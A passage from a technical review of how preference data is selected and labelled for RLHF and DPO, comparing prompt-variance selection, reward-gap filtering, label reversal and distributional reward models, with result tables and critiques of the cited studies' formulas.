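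### Selecting prompts by PVar

Guo and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations. To estimate each prompt's PVar, they sampled five responses and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. They then ran DPO separately on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half.

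They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. On both, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's responses with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long responses:

| Policy and prompts | AlpacaEval: top half | Random half | Bottom half | Arena-Hard: top half | Random half | Bottom half |
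|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 31.0% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 16.7% |

The top half beat the random half in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting those that use raw win rates on AlpacaEval, and tied in the other, but its average lead was only 1.6 points. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of each result at 1 to 2 points and report no repeated training runs, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance.

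The consistency of the results is better evidence. When the researchers lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01, the top half again beat the random half on every measure. (The Arena-Hard results for Mistral on Chatbot Arena are identical at both values of β, which suggests a copying error.) Across both values of β, the top half had the higher length-controlled win rate in all eight cases. If PVar made no difference and the cases were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The cases share prompts, so they aren't independent, but a small real benefit seems likely.

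The low-PVar prompts were still very useful. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 24.8% before training. Training on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest PVar raised it by 10.0 points, and training on the half with the highest PVar raised it by 11.4. This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' explanation that low-PVar prompts can produce only small updates. Their theorem also doesn't cover labels that always favour the higher-scoring response.

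### PVar compared with the largest reward gap

A simpler method is to select the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two of the five responses. One extreme response can make this gap large, but it has a limited effect on PVar. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 give a largest gap of 10 and a PVar of 0.10, while rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 give a largest gap of 8 and a PVar of 0.20.

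Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts from HH and from WebGPT, a set of factual questions, using Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Selecting the top half by PVar did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points in raw win rate and 1.1 in length-controlled win rate. These leads are again about the size of the standard error.

The results don't support the researchers' further claim that PVar's lead widens significantly with the smallest reward model. The lead in raw win rate averaged 1.7 points with the 8B model, 1.9 with the 3B model and 1.3 with the 1B model. The length-controlled lead was largest with the 3B model, followed by the 1B model and then the 8B model. Prompts chosen with the 1B model trained the policy about as well as those chosen with the 8B model, so a developer may be able to save compute by estimating PVar with a small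 reward model.

### The top 10% of UltraFeedback

Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's original responses and labels. The policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.0%, compared with 36.5% for the best checkpoint of a policy trained on the whole dataset. The length-controlled rates were 34.3% and 32.5%, and the Arena-Hard rates were 30.3% and 29.1%. Guo and colleagues call the difference in raw win rate significant, but half a point is well within the standard error. The results do show that training on a tenth of the prompts can work about as well as training on all of them.

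Guo and colleagues did not compare their selection with a random 10% of the data. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a random 10% in *Less is More*, using the same dataset and a slightly older Llama model. Training on 6,000 random pairs left the model's length-controlled win rate at 22.7%, about where it started, while training on the full set raised it to 28.6%. A random 10% would probably have done worse than the full set in Guo and colleagues' experiment too, so their selection likely helped.

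However, the experiment does not show that the method saves human annotation, because UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To reduce inconsistency between runs, it received all four responses at once and had to give reasons for its scores. The result might not carry over to human labels, which are usually noisier.

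The training pairs also came from different models than the responses used to calculate PVar. A prompt could have high PVar because Llama's own responses vary greatly, while the two responses in the dataset are nearly equal in quality. If selection still helps in this case, part of the benefit probably comes from the prompt itself, regardless of the training pair's reward gap.

### Filtering pairs by their reward gap

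Lin and colleagues select preference pairs instead of prompts. They argue that reward models learn best from pairs whose reward gaps are large and similar in size. They measure the variance of these gaps across the dataset, while PVar measures variance across responses to one prompt, so a dataset can have low variance in their sense and high PVar. For example, if every prompt had two responses with a reward gap of 4, each prompt would have a high PVar of 0.232, but the variance of the gaps across the dataset would be zero.

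Their argument compares two losses. One weights the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the winner. The other uses only the recorded label. With $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the average squared difference between the losses is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb E\big[(1-p)^2z^2\big]$$

Lin and colleagues then rewrite this as

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\big[\mathrm{Var}(p)+(\mathbb E[p]-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[z^2\big]$$

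and conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high on average and varies little.

The second formula requires $(1-p)^2$ and $z^2$ to be uncorrelated, but $p$ completely determines $z$. If half the pairs have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.99$, the first formula gives an error of 0.001 and the second gives 1.32, over a thousand times too large. The correct error for this mixed dataset is also lower than for a uniform one with $p=0.8$, which contradicts the claim that uniform gaps are better.

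Even for a single pair, the error doesn't fall steadily as the gap grows:

| $p$ | Error in the loss, $(1-p)^2z^2$ | Label variance, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.026 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

By this measure, evenly split pairs are perfect training data, because both labels give the same loss when the reward gap is zero. But the two labels push the gap in opposite directions, and the noise in that push is the label variance, which is highest for an even split. Label variance is therefore a good reason to prefer large gaps, but Lin and colleagues' formula is not.

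Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the pairs, use it to calculate each pair's absolute reward gap, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. They then train a new reward model on those pairs. Because this filter ignores the sign of the gap, it also keeps pairs where the first model gives the rejected response a much higher reward than the preferred one. In their experiments, the variance of the gaps fell only as a side effect of removing the small ones, so the results can't show that uniform gaps help.

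To check that the gap predicts agreement, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge 512 HH pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and it agreed with the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with the label less than half the time. The gap is therefore a useful signal, but this test measures how consistent one judge is with itself and provides little evidence about disagreement between people. The results also show that a small gap often doesn't mean a real tie, because if GPT-4 were indifferent, it would be unanimous on only about one pair in 2,048.

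Lin and colleagues tried keeping between 40% and 90% of the pairs and report the best proportion for each model. The figures are GPT-4's win rates for the policy's responses against the chosen responses in HH:

| Method and policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| RLHF, Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
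| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points, much more than in the PVar experiments. Picking the best of several results exaggerates the improvement over the full dataset, but the random subsets' results were picked the same way. Mistral did 4.5 points better with a random 60% of the pairs than with all of them, so chance differences of several points are likely.

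Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs, but it made the models more confident. It raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. If filtering also widened the reward gaps between the policy's own responses, the result would fit Razin and colleagues' theory that higher reward variance speeds up RLHF. Lin and colleagues didn't measure that variance, so the explanation is untested.

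### Which responses to pair

Another way to study reward gaps is to keep the prompts fixed and change which responses are paired. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They selected the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, plus those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained a separate DPO policy on each kind of pair for each of four starting models.

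With the highest-scoring response as the winner, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Loser | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
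| 2 SD above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Choosing a loser two standard deviations below the mean score worked best for all four models. Pairs with a small score gap did badly, and so did pairs with the largest gap, except on Mistral Instruct. Xiao and colleagues found that the largest-gap pairs produced the lowest training loss, and suspect overfitting. The size of the gap may not fully explain the result, because if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which makes the gap only about 16% larger than with a loser two standard deviations below. The lowest-scoring responses may also have unusual faults, such as broken text, from which the policy learns little about choosing between ordinary responses.

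Developers who sample only a few responses per prompt don't need to worry much about the lowest-scoring response being too extreme to use as the loser, because the lowest of five is typically about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the loser from five responses and the winner from as many as the developer can generate. With this method, performance generally improved as the number of samples rose to 200, but it didn't improve steadily when both the highest- and lowest-scoring responses came from the larger sample.

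### The quality of the chosen response

A pair with a large reward gap often has an especially good winner. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the gap and the winner's quality in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They used a Skywork reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality levels, trained DPO policies on different combinations of levels, and averaged results over three runs. On UltraFeedback, when the loser was always the worst response, improving the winner from "low" to "best" raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, worsening the loser from "high" to "worst" raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

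Their cleanest test kept the winners identical and changed only the losers. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset raised it by 0.8. By contrast, better winners raised it by 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed about the same. (Keeping the gap fixed while improving the winner also means improving the loser, so this second comparison changes two things at once.)

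Pan and colleagues also explain why very bad losers add little. If DPO draws winners from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers independently from $\pi_l$, its solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the sky prompt, suppose A makes up 80% of winners and 20% of losers, while B and C each make up 10% of winners and 40% of losers. The winner-to-loser ratios are 4, 0.25 and 0.25. If half the losers are replaced with gibberish that never wins, the ratios double to 8, 0.5 and 0.5, so the balance between A, B and C doesn't change. The policy also learns to avoid gibberish, which it probably never generated.

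The winners alone can account for most of the improvement. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the best UltraFeedback responses, it scored 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from DPO with the best and worst responses. However, those responses came from other models, some of them much stronger, so the model could learn a lot by imitating them. In the PVar experiments with self-generated pairs, the winners were only the policy's own best responses, so imitating them might help less.

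### Whether hard pairs help or harm

Pairs with small reward gaps could be valuable because they teach fine distinctions, or harmful because their labels are unreliable. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs at a time, selected by the winner's reward minus the loser's. One measure of the gap came from an external Skywork reward model. The other used the implicit rewards of a small model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. A negative gap means that the scoring model contradicts the label. The table shows GPT-4's win rates for the trained policies:

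| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External gap: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External gap: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External gap: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit gap: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit gap: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
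| Both gaps combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with gaps near zero did worse than random pairs in all six cases, although some differences are small for tests with 400 prompts. Pairs with negative gaps did far worse still. But large positive gaps did not always help. On Reddit summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps did much worse than random pairs, and on HH, the pairs with the largest gaps under the external reward model did no better than random pairs.

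The two measures of the gap were only weakly correlated, and combining them avoided the worst failures. Deng and colleagues convert each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and calculate

$$P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair ranks near the top only if both models support its label. In further tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, training on the top 10% of pairs by this measure gave a raw win rate about 4 points higher than training on the full dataset, and a length-controlled win rate 1 to 4 points higher.

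Deng and colleagues also show why training loss is a poor measure of data quality. Loss fell about as fast on pairs with very negative gaps as on pairs with very positive ones, although the negative-gap pairs made the policy much worse. Guo and colleagues found that loss fell fastest on high-PVar prompts and took this as support for their theory. The faster drop shows that those pairs are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that they are useful.

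*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects hard pairs, those with small implicit reward gaps, because they have larger gradients. On four datasets, training on the selected 10% of pairs matched training on all of them and beat five other selection methods. This conflicts with Deng and colleagues' results for small implicit gaps. Label quality may explain the difference. If nearly all the labels are correct, the pairs with small gaps are ones the policy hasn't learned yet, but if many labels are wrong, they are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled.

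Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use both ideas. They look for pairs that a reward model separates clearly but the policy does not yet, and score each pair by

$$M=|g|-|\hat g|$$

$g$ is the reward model's gap between the winner and the loser, and $\hat g$ is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for them. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so the researchers use those of SimPO, a DPO variant that scores a response by its log probability per token and needs no reference policy. The implicit gap therefore measures what the policy already favours, while Deng and colleagues' implicit gap comes from a model that has learned from preference labels. This difference partly explains why advice about implicit gaps conflicts.

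The absolute values in the formula protect against some reward model errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy scored the correct one 5.5 higher. This pair scores 0.7, which is below average, but without the absolute values it would score 11.7 and look extremely valuable. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval for the two models tested. Huang and colleagues also found that selecting by either gap alone helped, but by less.

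### Keeping, discarding and reversing labels

Selection can also correct a dataset instead of shrinking it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models. They began with about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels, and language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

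They checked the remaining millions of pairs automatically. They kept a pair without further review if their best reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.5, and asked language models to judge the others. They also trained another reward model only on human-checked labels. A second filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model. Unlike a gap filter, these checks consider only the direction of the preference, so a pair with a probability of 0.51 can pass as easily as one with 0.99.

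Liu and colleagues then took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed the labels and added them to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs had not improved on the initial model. The score on a benchmark of real human preferences also rose, from 77.3 to 79.8.

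Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong, or at least unpopular. But the main risk of reversing minority votes is that the reward model becomes too confident on pairs people disagree about. These benchmarks would not detect that, because they count one response in each pair as correct.

A smaller experiment suggests that giving annotators more guidance and better tools can remove some label errors. Human checking raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is not.

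### What changes along with variance

High-PVar prompts differ from low-PVar prompts in difficulty. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to every correct solution of a maths problem and a very low score to every wrong one. PVar is about 0.125 if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 0.045 if it solves it 90% or 10% of the time. Selecting by PVar would then favour problems of medium difficulty, which might be good training data because the policy can solve them but not reliably.

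Selecting by PVar can also change the mix of topics. A high-PVar subset could contain more requests that the policy sometimes refuses, such as the one about hacking a computer, or more open-ended questions like those in AlpacaEval. Guo and colleagues didn't match the subsets by topic, so a difference in topics could explain a lead of one or two points.

PVar is also related to the quality of the winner. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five responses is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the policy's average, so the winner is a bigger improvement on the policy's usual response when a prompt's scores vary more. Pan and colleagues found that better winners mattered more than wider gaps, which makes winner quality a serious alternative explanation.

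PVar also depends on the scoring model. Xiao and colleagues plotted scores for 400 responses to each of two prompts. With a Skywork reward model, the standard deviations were 3.7 and 5.4, giving PVars of about 0.18 and 0.20 if the scores are normally distributed. With ArmoRM, which uses a much narrower scale, the standard deviations were 0.004 and 0.010, and PVar would be close to zero. The Skywork figures would imply that two annotators agree on 86 to 90% of pairs, compared with the usual 60 to 70% in surveys, so high PVar from such a model is weak evidence that people agree.

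In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues used the same Skywork model to select the prompts and label the pairs. If that model scores detailed answers higher, it will give high PVar to prompts whose responses vary in detail and label the more detailed response as the winner. A GPT-4 judge with a similar bias would favour the resulting policy. Length-controlled scores reduce this problem for length, but not for formatting or tone.

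A better experiment would match prompts by topic, success rate and the winner's reward, then vary only the spread of the other responses. One model would select the data, people would label it for training, and different people would compare the resulting policies. Each condition would have several training runs. Pan and colleagues came closest to this design by keeping the winners fixed and averaging three runs. They found gains of 0.8 and 1.4 points from wider gaps, much less than most of the filtering methods achieved.

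## Experiments with models that represent disagreement

PVar and reward-gap filters depend on a reward model's probabilities, which can imply much more agreement than surveys of annotators show. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are at least less confident on pairs that divide people, and found that they mostly aren't. Other researchers have since tried to build the disagreement into the reward model or into the DPO loss. Their models often do better than standard ones, but much of the improvement may come from other changes made at the same time.

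### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets for which they had each annotator's labels. Some were Bradley-Terry models, and others were regression models that learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The researchers trained each kind once on labels aggregated across annotators and once on each annotator's individual labels, then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

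The regression model trained on aggregated labels gave an average reward gap of 1.57 points on pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, and 1.22 on pairs where annotators disagreed about the better response. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, so strong disagreement did not narrow the gap further. The other reward models also scored contested pairs much like uncontested ones.

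Some of this confidence is justified, because a three-to-one vote counts as disagreement even though most annotators prefer one response. Confidence on ties is harder to justify. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters gave the higher-scored response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs on which annotators agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average probability it assigned to the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. But it still didn't identify the contested pairs. AI judges didn't either. A judge with the Arena-Hard instructions named a winner on 73.1% of agreed MultiPref pairs and 73.8% of contested ones.

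### Predicting a distribution of opinions

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict how opinions vary. Their mean-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single number, so the difference between two responses' rewards is also normally distributed. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual labels.

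Such a model can distinguish a pair of responses that most annotators consider tied from a pair that divides them evenly. If the average difference is zero for both pairs, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for the first and 2 for the second, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the first pair a tie. For the second, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one response or the other. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a reward gap of zero.

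Another model predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the model predicts many ones and many fives, and the product of the two shares measures how divisive it is.

To compare the models, the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For standard reward models, they treated a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicted correctly:

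| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
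| Mean-variance, winner only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model of the same size on each dataset, with similar accuracy. The baseline was poor, however, and a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks a contested pair below an uncontested one about 35% of the time. The "winner only" model uses an earlier loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Its low accuracy suggests that labels for ties and strength matter as much as the predicted variance.

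Standard models score below 0.5 probably because the other pairs include ties. The regression model's gaps were smallest on ties (0.86 on average), so a small gap more often meant indifference than disagreement.

The researchers did not train a policy with these models, but used one to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 had some responses that complied and others that refused, and 8 were underspecified. In all 21 cases, WildBench's AI judge preferred the response that complied. Developers could use this method to find prompts on which a benchmark penalises a defensible choice.

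### Soft labels in reward models and DPO

A simpler way to represent disagreement is to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on soft labels. The model can do this only by shrinking the reward gap, and Fang and colleagues confirmed that soft labels produce smaller gaps than majority labels.

Soft labels make the model less overconfident. Fang and colleagues trained models on PersonalLLM, another dataset with split votes, and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Accuracy was almost the same with majority labels (59.5%) and soft labels (59.2%), but cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 1.25 with majority labels and 0.73 with soft ones. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, so even the soft-label model was too confident.

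In DPO, the usual way to use a soft label is the cDPO loss, with the share of votes in place of a fixed error rate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposed an alternative. If a share $\hat p$ of votes favours the first response, the method replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, and the loser's with the same average using reversed weights. It does this for both the policy and the reference policy. The logarithm of a geometric average is an ordinary average of logarithms, so the method in effect replaces the implicit rewards $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ with

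$$\hat p\,\hat r_1+(1-\hat p)\,\hat r_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\hat p)\,\hat r_1+\hat p\,\hat r_2$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the original gap, $u=\hat r_1-\hat r_2$, multiplied by $2\hat p-1$. The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,u\big)$$

An even vote makes the loss constant, and the policy learns nothing from the pair. By contrast, cDPO would actively pull the two responses' implicit rewards together. For a vote of three to one, the weights on a pair's gradient are:

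| Implicit reward gap, $u$ | DPO | cDPO with soft label | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.06 |

Both soft-label methods start with the same weight. cDPO then stops widening the gap once it matches the vote, at log 3 (about 1.10), while geometric averaging keeps pushing the policy towards the majority's choice. Geometric averaging therefore slows learning from contested pairs without preserving the disagreement in the final policy.

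The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2-XS with each method and compared its responses with GPT-4's. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model won 16.2% of comparisons when trained with DPO, 16.1% with cDPO and 19.8% with geometric averaging. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans with more close votes, it won 66.2%, 35.7% and 72.4% respectively. Yet cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the labeller preferred. The researchers attribute this mismatch to always choosing the most probable next token when generating text, which favours a policy that concentrates on one kind of response over one that matches the spread of preferences.

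The evaluation also favoured methods that follow the majority. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels and a version of the same model judged the results, so the experiment involved no disagreement between people. A policy that still sometimes produces a response that 25% of people prefer would lose most comparisons involving that response, even if users valued the variety. These results are good evidence that soft labels can raise win rates, but not that they help a policy serve people with different preferences.

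### Why a Gaussian reward model has no fixed scale

A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, much as the mean-variance model does. The chance that an annotator prefers the first response is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because people disagree about it, while response B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{4.25})$, so 69% of people should prefer A.

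If we multiply both means and both standard deviations by a positive constant $c$, the probability stays the same:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{cr_1-cr_2}{\sqrt{c^2s_1^2+c^2s_2^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,(r_1-r_2)}{c\,\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

With means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 20 and 5, A still gets 69% of the vote. No number of comparisons can show which version is right. Khorasani and colleagues point out that, in a similar model, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model used in RLHF could therefore have high reward variance on one prompt and low reward variance on another purely because of an arbitrary choice of scale.

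Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model avoids the problem because its cutoffs are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying everything by ten would turn many predicted ties into significant preferences, and the predictions would no longer match the labels. Ordinary win-or-lose labels provide no such reference point. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a Gaussian model trained on soft labels alone was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model, and the Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

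### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues add labels that say whether a response is better than each of two fixed quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. This amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points at which $\Phi$ takes those values, then

$$r-\tau_1=s\,z_1,\qquad r-\tau_2=s\,z_2$$

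Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If response A exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0. The standard deviation is then 2/(1 − 0) = 2, and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. If response B exceeds them 97.7% and 2.3% of the time, $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is −2, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and its mean is 0. The version of A with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 would exceed the thresholds 71% and 67% of the time, which doesn't match the new labels. One threshold would not be enough, because a response that exceeds −1 84% of the time could also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

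Existing preference datasets mostly lack labels of this kind, so the researchers generated them. They scored each response with a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The reward model then trained on people's soft labels and the generated labels together. These are the results for models with 3 billion parameters:

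| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench accuracy | HelpSteer3: RewardBench accuracy | HelpSteer3: PPE-P accuracy | PersonalLLM: PPE-P accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Gaussian, soft labels | 73.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Two thresholds, Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
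| Two thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| Two thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

RewardBench is a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The researchers also report improvements on HelpSteer2, their fourth dataset. Gains on human preferences were much smaller than on RewardBench, and on MultiPref the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored higher on PPE-P (59.3%) than the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels (58.2%).

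The theory may not explain these gains. Skywork and DeepSeek contain a lot of information about which responses are good, and the reward model gets some of it through the labels. A fair test would give a Bradley-Terry model the same labels as an extra training signal, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

The learned standard deviation may also reflect little of how much people disagree. The equations assume that the threshold labels and the annotators' votes reflect the same varying opinions, but each label records whether a single AI score is above or below the threshold. If a response divides people but Skywork always rates it highly, the label is always "good", which pushes the predicted standard deviation down. Threshold labels from several people per response would solve this problem.

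Fang and colleagues also used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, and measured quality with a separate, larger reward model. The two-threshold models selected the best responses in best-of-N sampling and stayed stable when used to train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO, the Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels soon led to reward hacking, although they had done about as well as the soft-label model in best-of-N sampling. Soft labels seem to have helped here even without a separate estimate of variance.

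Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean improved best-of-N results further. This favours responses that the model is sure about, but it can also select a response that most people like less. With a penalty of one standard deviation, response A (mean 1, standard deviation 2) scores −1 and response B (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) scores −0.5, so the policy would choose B although 69% of people prefer A. Measuring quality with a single reward model can't show whether people would accept that trade-off.

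### A noise scale for each prompt

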